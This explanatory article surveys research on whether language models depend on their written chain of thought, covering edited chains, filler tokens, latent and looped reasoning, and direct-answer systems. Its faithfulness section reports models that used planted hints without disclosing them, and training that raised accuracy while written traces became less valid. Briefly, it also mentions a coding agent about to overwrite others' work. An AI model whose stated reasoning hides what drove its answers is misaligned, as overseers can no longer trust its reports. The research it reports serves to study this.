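In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The damaged solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash was given 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large recomputed the same number without saying where the mistake was.

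GPT-4o mini's error shows that it used the content of the step. Gemini also used the content when it corrected the step, because it read the number, compared it with the question and wrote a replacement. Robustness to damaged steps is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on its chain when the model can write new steps. Robustness to missing steps has the same problem. Their absence had little effect on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote out the missing calculations itself before answering. The results for changed units are less reliable, since many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer.

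The benchmark supplied these partial solutions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead edited nine open reasoning models' own chains. They made seven kinds of edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, scrambled it with random characters, or added a false mathematical fact. After each edit, the model continued its chain eight times, and they counted it as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

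On 600 mathematics problems that all the models had originally solved, most models recovered almost every time from edits to their reasoning chains. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the chains more than three times as long on average, although two models account for much of this and the median increase was 158%. The models often wrote something like "Wait, hold on" after the inserted text and returned to the problem. On logic questions, adding just the word "Wait" after the inserted opening of an unrelated chain raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the edit was made.

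Recovery depended more on which model continued the chain than on the steps already written. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered in 65% of cases after an edit to its own chain, and in 67% when it took over a chain from the much stronger QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B took over the small model's chain, it recovered in 97% of cases. The experimenters made these swaps 30% of the way through the chain, when much of the work may still have remained.

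These recoveries are consistent with the collapse found by He and colleagues, who forced an answer right after the edit. Von Recum and colleagues let the model keep writing, sometimes for thousands more tokens. A model can need a chain to solve a problem and still be able to rebuild that chain after losing part of it.

The results on paraphrasing look harder to reconcile. In the 2023 experiments, the more of a chain the experimenters paraphrased, the more often the model reached its original answer. This was evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, because rewording half of a chain should have broken such a code. But of the seven edits that von Recum and colleagues made, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, and it shortened the chains of seven of the nine models.

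Both can be true. In an ordinary chain, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about earlier steps. After a paraphrase removed such phrases, the share in the continuation was under 8%. The paraphrase kept the results in the chain, but the models imitated its more confident style and checked those results less. The wording of earlier steps can therefore matter while a model is still writing, because it affects which steps come next.

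### Dots in place of words

If the written steps help only by giving the model more computation, tokens without content should work as well. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task on which they do. The model gets a list of two-digit numbers, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and has to say whether any three of them have first digits that add up to a multiple of ten and second digits that do too. Here 75, 22 and 13 meet the condition, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

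One way to solve this is to write down the sum of every pair, digit by digit, and look for a third number that cancels it. For example, the sum of 75 and 22 is 97, which 13 cancels. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, and no pair's sum depends on another's, so a network can compute all 66 sums at once if it has a token to hold each one. These tokens can all be dots. One layer computes a pair's sum at each dot, the next checks whether a number in the list cancels that sum, and the final token checks whether there was a match at any dot.

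Pfau and colleagues trained a small 4-layer transformer from scratch. It got every list right with dots before its answer, but did poorly on longer lists without them, even after five times as much training. In a second task, the instructions for decoding the numbers came only at the end of the input. The filler in this task was a repetition of the input, and the model scored 94%.

The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded only when its training mixed dots with chains that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Training with chains in which earlier results determined the next step, as in human reasoning, did not work. Dots also add no depth, so they can't replace a chain that tracks the five cups. Filler can therefore match a chain on the task in this experiment but reduce accuracy to the level of guessing on the different kind of task used by He and colleagues.

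Filler dots did not improve the accuracy of commercial models from 2023, but some recent large models do better at mathematics with filler tokens that carry no content, even without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but never to the level of an ordinary chain of thought.

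The effect of filler varies with the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds helped with counting variables, none helped with nested arithmetic, and only some helped with multiplication. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped following the answer format. Some of the gains may not come from extra work on the problem, since in one test filler still helped when its tokens could not draw on the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides better evidence of hidden calculation. In several open models, intermediate values could be read from the network's internal numbers at the filler tokens, and the answers depended on the information at those tokens.

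### Learning from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that, unlike dots, has a meaning, but describes a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. They trained some models only on mazes and solutions. For others, they added a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considers and its estimates of their distance from the start and the goal. For a third set, they paired each maze and its correct solution with the trace from an unrelated maze.

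On the type of maze used in training, models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, while models trained with the right traces solved 79.9% and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. On a second type of maze, which had loops, models trained with the right traces solved 56.2% and those trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%. The models trained with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. After further training with rewards for correct solutions, they solved 99.5% of the first type of maze, compared with 89.6% for models trained with the right traces.

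Traces can therefore help even when their content is irrelevant to the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The irrelevant text may provide room for parallel computation, as the dots do. It also can't mislead the model the way a relevant trace can if it doesn't stay correct for thousands of tokens. The experiment doesn't establish either explanation.

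The result fits Kambhampati's view of the chain as an aid to approximate retrieval, and the group's *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating such text as thinking. But these were small models trained on one formal task, and those trained on swapped traces had learned from the start that the trace contained no information about the maze. The small transformers that tracked five cups, by contrast, had learned to depend on the content of their chains. How much the content matters depends on how a model has learned to use it. Valmeekam and colleagues also report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on the mazes. This extends the finding beyond models trained from scratch, but not to the chains a model usually produces for mathematics or programming.

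### Why removable steps can still matter

The figure that critics cite most often comes from researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it and asking the model for its final answer straight away. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score of a step is

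½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|),

where the effect is the difference in the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose that, with the earlier steps intact, changing a step lowers the probability of 6 dollars from 0.95 to 0.93, and that with the earlier steps changed, it lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

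Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition problems, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. A few steps had large effects. In an older model's chains on AIME, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

A step can affect the final answer and still score low, because the test requires an answer immediately after that step. When a model has written only that an apple costs 15 ÷ 5 = 3, it may not yet be able to give the price of an orange, and changing the 3 to a 4 won't alter that. The step then scores about zero, even though the 18, the 12 and the 6 all depend on it. This may be one reason why later steps scored higher on average. A model may also detect a wrong number and ignore it, as Gemini did with the typo. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method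 is approximate and can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

Experimenters also deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains. Removing the lower-scoring half preserved most of the model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, in chains four models wrote for MATH-500, experimenters could delete more than 90% of the steps, one at a time, without changing the answer another model gave after reading the rest.

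A step can be removable because the chain repeats it, so removable steps don't prove that the chain contributes little to the answer. If a chain states each of five results twice, deleting any one of its ten sentences does no harm, and 100% of its steps count as redundant. Deleting both sentences that state the same result could still change the answer. A test that removes one step at a time would give this chain the same score as one that the model never needed.

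Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer more often when the sentences contained different evidence, which suggests that repetition explains some of the low figures. They had models classify film reviews, some with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer in 3% of cases with a single cue and 35% with conflicting cues, compared with 8% and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

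A finished chain may also state its answer several times. Deleting half of the chain then tests how much text a model needs to read off the answer, rather than how much it needed to find the answer. This is also why models that lose more than half their accuracy without the entire chain can still do without most of its sentences.

Getting a model to write less gives better evidence of waste. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains, after which it used 488 tokens per competition problem instead of 732 and still solved 88% of the problems. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is about 33%.) So about a third of the text was unnecessary for that model on those problems.

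Easy problems make the written steps look more redundant than they are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B answers a GSM8K question correctly, its chain often contains no step that made a difference, because the model would almost always have answered correctly anyway. The steps that did matter on GSM8K mostly led to wrong answers. In correct chains on AIME, the steps that most often mattered were those in which the model dealt with its own uncertainty, which fits the evidence that expressions of doubt help models recover.

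### A real conflict over deleting steps

Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, this changed the answer in 1.4% of cases for Kimi-K2.5, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, in line with the other studies. But it changed the answer in 87.5% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and in 91% to 93% for two models that had learned from R1. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps.

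*How Much Thinking is Enough?* found the opposite for R1 and a model that had learned from it, with fewer than one step in ten affecting the answer. Differences in method don't easily explain this. A separate model read the chains in that study and may have filled in missing steps, but the problems were also harder, which should have made single steps more important.

The high figures are probably less reliable. When o4-mini saw only one sentence of its reasoning about a film review, it repeated its original verdict 1.6% of the time. Guessing would have matched that verdict about half the time, so most of the replies probably contained no verdict that the grading program could count, as with Kimi's direct answers. If replies to chains with a missing sentence had the same fault, the program would have counted each one as a changed answer. To resolve the conflict, someone would need to repeat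 both tests on the same chains and read the replies.

### Whether the chain reports what produced the answer

The measure that Basu and Chakraborty call faithfulness tests whether a model's answer depends on each written step. The model that copied its answer from a note in the prompt would score well on such a test, because its answer follows from those steps.

To test faithfulness, experimenters need to know independently what influenced the answer. They can plant a hint and see whether the chain mentions it. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Chen and others in which reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1% to 20% of cases. The maze traces can also be checked, because a program can verify every line of an A\* trace. Among the correct solutions from models trained on the right traces, 97.7% had a valid trace on the first type of maze and 81.1% on the second. Further training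 with rewards for correct solutions raised accuracy on the second type from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share with valid traces fell to 43.4%.

Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write steps that reflect how they reach their answers. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a model wrote a correct check of its work but did not use it, and gave a wrong answer based on earlier errors. They got the right answer in up to 51% of these cases by adjusting the model's internal numbers at the sentences containing the check.

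Unfaithful chains are not evidence that a model could do without them. A hint lets a model answer without solving the problem, so hint tests mostly show what happens when the model has little need for the chain. Baherwani and colleagues describe an argument by Korbak and others that hard problems often force a model to write out its reasoning. Where that is true, the chain has to contain the intermediate results in some form, though not necessarily in English.

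## Models that answer without writing out steps

Removing a model's chain of thought doesn't show how well it could have answered if it had been trained to work without one. Some researchers train networks to directly produce the answers that other systems reach through many steps. Others use latent reasoning, in which the model still works through steps but doesn't write them out.

### Removing the chain a little at a time

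A model can learn to write out a chain of steps and later learn to answer without it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes every number backwards, starting with the units, so the chain reads 84 + 063 and the answer 804. Once the model could write such chains, the researchers removed the first eight tokens of each chain and trained it further. They removed eight more with every pass through the training data, until the answer came immediately after the question.

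The table shows the share of problems that GPT-2 Small got right after three kinds of training.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | Trained on answers only | Chain removed gradually | Chain written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 74 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 148 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 246 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network that failed at four-digit multiplication and the one that could multiply nine-digit numbers have the same layers and both answer directly, but they were trained differently. A chain can therefore help in two ways. A model can learn from it during training, or use it to store intermediate results while answering. For these problems, learning from chains during training was enough. This is consistent with the theory, since a fixed number of layers can in principle multiply numbers of any length. The model can also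 do some work in sequence as it writes the answer. An 18-digit product takes 18 passes through the network, and because the model writes the units digit first, each digit can build on the ones before it.

The method has limits. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed part of the chain, but with the rest removed it got over 70% right at four times the normal speed. On GSM8K's word problems, Mistral 7B scored 0.38 after training on answers only, 0.51 after gradual removal and 0.68 with written steps. Phi-3, a model half that size, gained almost nothing from gradual removal, scoring 0.31 with it, 0.28 without it and 0.74 with written steps.

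Training was also unstable. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random starting point, but one learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. Removing 16 tokens at a time instead of eight made training fail. Removing a chain of 8,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, would take 1,000 passes through the data at eight tokens per pass.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trained one network to predict the internal activations of another that wrote out its steps. With this method, GPT-2 Small could multiply four-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit products right. How well a model can answer directly therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a better method than gradually removing the steps may exist.

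### Chess without search

A chess engine normally chooses a move by searching through the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to play without this search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, taking 50 milliseconds over each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another.

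They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During play, the model rates each legal move in a separate forward pass, about 30 in a typical position, and a program picks the highest-rated move. The passes don't depend on each other, so they could all run at the same time.

This system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so it had not simply memorised them.

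Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish with the time limit used to make the training data. At that difference, Stockfish should take about 92% of the points in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the model's rating was 2895 against people but 2299 against programs. People tend to resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

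Whether an opponent plays on instead of resigning matters because the network had trouble finishing games it was winning. When many moves led to an almost certain win, it rated them about equally and could start toward a different win each turn, sometimes until the win was gone. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its five best moves a win probability above 99% and Stockfish agreed. So the player rated 2895 used search, but only in positions that were already won. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it needed a separate rule to avoid draws by repetition.

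Search still helps strong networks. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran, the best network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program, went from 1992 to 2470. Adding layers did not make up for the lack of search. With the number of parameters held fixed, smaller versions of the new network solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A better design may help more than extra layers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer built for playing strength instead of imitation, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it about as large as their network play better with less computation.

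Direct answering can therefore replace much of the search in chess, if the search is done during training instead. That is practical when a program can supply billions of correct answers, but no such program exists for most of the problems people give to reasoning models.

### Long proofs and immediate verdicts

Most positions in a new chess game are new to the network, but on average they are no harder than those it trained on. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested models on problems that needed more steps than any in their training data. The researchers generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "if … then". A program tried to prove each statement by applying rules in a fixed order and backing up at dead ends. It recorded the search in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

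Tong and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to judge whether statements were true. Some models learned to give the verdict immediately, while others learned to write out the whole proof search first. The researchers trained all the models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for their group, and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

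The statements fell into four groups that differed in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in the proof search, including those in dead ends. Breadth is the number of essentially different statements of a given size. The title compares the broad, shallow groups to a boule (a round loaf) and the narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

One broad group used all the connectives and another used only "if … then". In a narrow group, the answer depended on whether a claim appears in a list. For example, "if *p*, then *q* or *r* or *p*" is true because *p* is in the list. The deepest group was about pigeons in holes. For example, if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, it does not follow that they share hole 2 or hole 3, because pigeon 1 could be in hole 1. With more pigeons and holes, proofs of such statements can become exponentially long.

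The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter version for the pigeons and the 32-billion-parameter version for the rest. The lengths are calculated from the total number of tokens in each group.

| Group | Average tokens per statement and proof | Right, immediate verdict | Right, proof first | No verdict, proof first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives (broad) | 390 | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
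| Only "if … then" (broad) | 1,050 | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Finding a claim in a list (narrow) | 9,000 | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeons and holes (narrow and deep) | 20,000 | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing the proof helped on both broad groups of problems and hurt on both narrow ones. It hurt most on the pigeon problems, where Tong and colleagues reported a gap of up to 50 percentage points. The direction was the same for Gemma and Llama. This is surprising, because written steps should help most on problems with many steps.

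Much of the gap comes from unfinished proofs. On the pigeon statements, the proof-writing model gave no verdict in almost half the cases, and each of those counted as wrong. The models could handle at most 32,000 tokens. These statements and proofs average about 20,000, and the test used the longer half, so some of the proofs may not have fitted. When the model did reach a verdict, it was right about 72% of the time. If it had done equally well on the rest, the gap would have been 11 points instead of 47. The unfinished cases were probably harder, though, so 11 points may be too low.

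The high score for immediate verdicts may not mean that the model worked out the answers. In the pigeon test, 87% of the statements were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten the model's 83.4%. The model did not always answer "false", since it correctly judged all the true statements and 81% of the false ones. But the 51,000 statements contain only 36 arrangements of pigeons and holes, each written with brackets in many different places. Moving the brackets can change the length of the proof search without changing whether the statement is true. If the same arrangement occurred in training with a shorter proof, a model could recognise it instead of working out the answer.

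On the "if … then" statements, a different imbalance made immediate verdicts look worse than they were. 99% of the training statements were true, but 86% of the test statements were false. A model could do almost perfectly in training by always answering "true", and the models that answered immediately recognised only 27% of the false statements in the test. If true and false statements count equally, their score rises to 59% and the score with proofs falls to between 67% and 70%, which reduces the lead of proofs from 42 points to about 10.

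Seeing proofs in training did not account for all of the benefit on the broad groups. Tong and colleagues took models that had learned to write proofs and trained some of them further to answer immediately. On statements with all connectives, these models had a median score of 69%, compared with 82% for those that continued with proofs. However, the switch was sudden, whereas removing steps gradually worked for multiplication.

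The written proofs were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 outputs per group from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model labeled 37 of the "if … then" statements true, but only one had a valid proof. None of the 15 proofs for the pigeon problems were valid, but all 32 for the list problems were.

To see whether the same pattern occurs elsewhere, Tong and colleagues studied one-layer transformers on a much simpler task. Given a chain of facts such as "A implies B" and "B implies C", the network had to determine whether one symbol implies another further along the chain. When the number of separate chains doubled, the accuracy of immediate answers for symbols far apart fell to about a quarter, while networks that first listed the symbols in a chain stayed accurate. But to handle chains twice as long, a network that listed the symbols had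 to be four times as wide, while one that answered immediately had to be only twice as wide.

In that case, a longer list makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by Tong and Çakar, gives this dilution as the likely reason long chains hurt performance. Dilution may also contribute to the errors on the pigeon statements, but the unfinished proofs explain them more directly.

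The study by Tong and colleagues shows that supervised training on correct steps can produce a worse model than training on answers alone. It doesn't show that an ordinary reasoning model would do worse with its chain than without it. The models in the study learned to copy one search, dead ends included, and nothing in their training rewarded a shorter route. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 gives a model credit for a right answer whatever method it used, and no such credit if the chain never reaches an answer. A model trained this way could learn to look for a free hole instead of going through every rule of logic. It might still run out of tokens on hard problems, but Tong and colleagues rightly say that their results don't settle how such models behave.

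### A commercial model that returns only decisions

For many everyday decisions, a customer may need only an immediate answer. In September 2026 the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that reads text but cannot write any. A customer sends it text or data with questions and their possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. It can choose among up to 255 options, place something on a scale with 2 to 10 levels, or answer yes or no.

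Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), from a website that publishes tests of the model, gives the example of a support ticket about a failed payout. Jev assigned the ticket to the billing team with a probability of 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that they wanted a refund, and it rated the customer as frustrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same four answers in words. Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini took 1.38 seconds.

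*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) makes much larger claims. "System One" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Diogo Almeida, the company's founder, says that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and is 40 to 200 times as fast as leading language models of similar intelligence on the tasks it is meant for, which include classifying, routing, scoring and extracting information. Almeida also says that Jev never returns an answer of the wrong type and "*can't* hallucinate".

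The claim about types follows from the design, because Jev can only choose among the answers it receives. But it can still choose the wrong one, so "can't hallucinate" is true only in a narrow sense. In another example from Jevals, a coding agent was about to run a command that could overwrite other people's work. Jev gave a probability of 0.50 to asking a person first and 0.49 to blocking the command. Both are valid answers, so a guarantee about types doesn't help to decide between them. The probabilities help if Jev is well calibrated, as TypeSafe claims, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

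The speed advantage was also smaller in Jevals's tests. Jev's median response time was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models, so it was at most about five times as fast. Part of the response time may be network delay in reaching TypeSafe's servers on the American West Coast, where the company runs its own tests. A thousand decisions cost 3 to 4 cents with Jev and between 2 cents and $1.50 with the others.

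Jev is a plausible substitute for a reasoning model where written steps add little, as in the sentiment tests with only two categories. It isn't meant for problems with dependent steps. It answers each question independently of its other answers, so if one decision depends on another, the customer's program has to send another request. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, calls it "a smart `if` statement", which fits because Jev makes single judgments and ordinary code determines their sequence.

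### Thoughts that never become words

A network can also work in steps without writing them out. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the numbers from the last layer straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. They call each such list of numbers a continuous thought and the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

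The training resembles the gradual removal of a chain. The model first learns to write out its steps. Then Hao and colleagues replaced the first step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. They used GPT-2 and tested it on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that they designed. A ProsQA question gives many made-up facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find the path through them that leads to the answer. These are the percentages it got right:

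| What the model did before answering | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote out its steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Used continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Read blank tokens in their place, after the same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Nothing, after the same gradual training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Nothing, after training on answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

On GSM8K, the model scored about 10 points higher with continuous thoughts than with blank tokens, so it did use what it fed back. But it still scored 9 points lower than with written steps, and only 4 points higher than the version of GPT-2 that Deng and colleagues had trained to answer without any chain, which scored 30%.

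Continuous thoughts contributed almost nothing to the model's clear gain over written steps on ProsQA. The model did nearly as well with blank tokens or nothing in their place, so most of the gain must have come from the gradual training.

That weakens Hao and colleagues' conclusion that a Coconut model explores several paths at once before it settles on one, whereas a model that writes has to commit itself at every step. Their evidence comes from interrupting the model after one or two continuous thoughts and making it continue in words. In one puzzle, after one thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different path. The model may well explore several paths at once, but it evidently doesn't have to in order to solve these puzzles.

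Continuous thoughts also depend on text during training. When Hao and colleagues trained a model to use them from the start, with no written steps to replace, it got 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than direct answering. Training is also slow because each continuous thought needs its own forward pass and the passes have to run in order, whereas an ordinary model can train on all the tokens of a written chain at once.

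Later methods vary what they feed back into the network. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a network to produce the right answer and to match, at certain steps, the internal numbers of a version that writes out its reasoning. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, which feeds back a blend of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If 18 and 30 are both likely to be the next number, the model can carry both forward.

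### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. With 8 layers and 10 loops, information passes through 80 layers, but the model stores only 8. The number of loops can grow with the problem, which avoids the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute. Geiping and others proposed a language model of this kind in 2025.

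*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that loops can replace steps in a written chain of thought. The paper constructs a looped transformer that can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With *L* loops per token, it needs to write only 1/*L* as many tokens as the same construction without loops. For example, if the unlooped version needs 1,000 tokens, a version with ten loops per token needs 100. The looped version still performs 1,000 steps, but a reader can see only the result of every ten.

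This theoretical construction assumes that the network's memory already contains the input in the right arrangement, and it doesn't show that training would find such a network. Zhou and Lu suspect that training gets harder as *L* grows, because the training text contains only every *L*-th step and nothing corrects the steps in between. Coconut had the same difficulty when it had no written steps to learn from.

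On puzzles with a fixed format, training can correct a network's intermediate steps by grading an answer after each round. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews several small networks trained this way, including some that Ge and Liao helped develop. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang et al., 2025), which has 27 million parameters in two parts. The first part runs for several steps while the second stays fixed, then the second updates and the cycle repeats. On a Sudoku, the network fills in the whole grid early on, with many rule violations that gradually disappear over later rounds.

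Wang and others trained the network from scratch on about 1,000 examples per task. According to Ge and Liao, it reliably solved very hard Sudokus on which models that wrote out their steps failed entirely. It also found the shortest routes through many 30 by 30 mazes, where those models scored zero. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general reasoning, it scored 40.3%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort with 34.5% and Claude 3.7 with 21.2%. But those two are general-purpose models from early 2025, while the small network can do only the kind of puzzle it has trained on and can't read word problems.

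Later experiments suggest that the repetition matters more than the division into two parts. A single stack of eight layers, run repeatedly, did about as well on Sudoku as the two-part model. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, outperforms the original with only 7 million parameters. Part of its success has little to do with reasoning in steps, because replacing attention with a simpler operation suited to a small fixed grid raised its Sudoku accuracy from about 75% to 87%. Ge and Liao also describe a simpler network that feeds the original puzzle back in at each step. Removing that input made its performance much worse.

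These networks are good evidence that a system can solve hard puzzles in many steps without writing any text. Ge and Liao leave open whether the method works for language, where there is often no single correct answer for each round to move towards. Coconut and its successors handle language, but Coconut did worse on GSM8K than writing out the steps did.

### Written and hidden steps compared

In principle, each kind of step has an advantage over the other. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a network of operations, some of which need the results of others. The network's size is the number of operations in it, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from the question to the answer. The orange problem has a size of 5 and a depth of 4, because subtracting the change can happen at the same time as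 another operation. Combining 64 cup moves in pairs has a size of 63 but a depth of only 6.

Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can solve a problem in a number of steps proportional to the problem's size, and that continuous thoughts or loops can solve it in a number proportional to its depth. A chain handles one operation at a time, while a long enough list of internal numbers can hold the results of many operations at once. Using continuous thoughts or loops saves only one step in five on the orange problem, but nearly all the steps on a long list of cup moves.

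Hidden steps require a network whose size grows with the number of operations, while a written chain does not. A looped model also recomputes everything at each round, so using fewer rounds can shorten the wait without reducing the amount of computation.

They also prove a limit on written steps. For inputs of length *n*, a model with about (log *n*)ᵏ hidden steps can solve exactly the problems that circuits of that depth can solve, if the circuits have the same types of gates as TC0. A model with the same number of written tokens can solve only problems that circuits of depth (log *n*)ᵏ⁻¹ can solve. For *k* = 1, a model with about log *n* written tokens stays in TC0, which already contains a single forward pass, while about log *n* hidden steps are enough to track five cups. Like the ceiling on the cup problem, this difference depends on the unproved assumption that deeper circuits can do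 more.

Their experiments with small trained networks fit this result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks. The first task is the same type as the cup problem, with 64 moves. The last is to find the smallest number of changes that turn one string into another.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
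| Combining moves | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a route exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Comparing two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Six loops, the number of rounds that pairing requires, were enough for the 64 moves. The network needed more rounds with written steps on every task, though with 64 written steps it did slightly better than with eight loops on two of the four. In the first row, 32 written steps were enough for 64 moves. This supports the view that training, not depth, caused He and colleagues' small transformers to fail when they skipped every second move.

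Written steps have the advantage when a problem calls for random choices. For example, there may be too many possible timetables to check each one against a set of conditions, but one can often get a good estimate of how many fit by drawing timetables at random and counting those that do. A model that writes out steps can do this because each token is a random draw, so different parts of a chain can try different cases. The hidden steps that Xu and Sato study involve no chance. Under another standard but unproved assumption, they show that written chains can give reliable estimates for some counting problems where such hidden steps cannot. In one experiment, a network had to colour the points of a diagram at random so that connected points had different colours. With written steps, it produced the valid colourings much more evenly than a looped network did.

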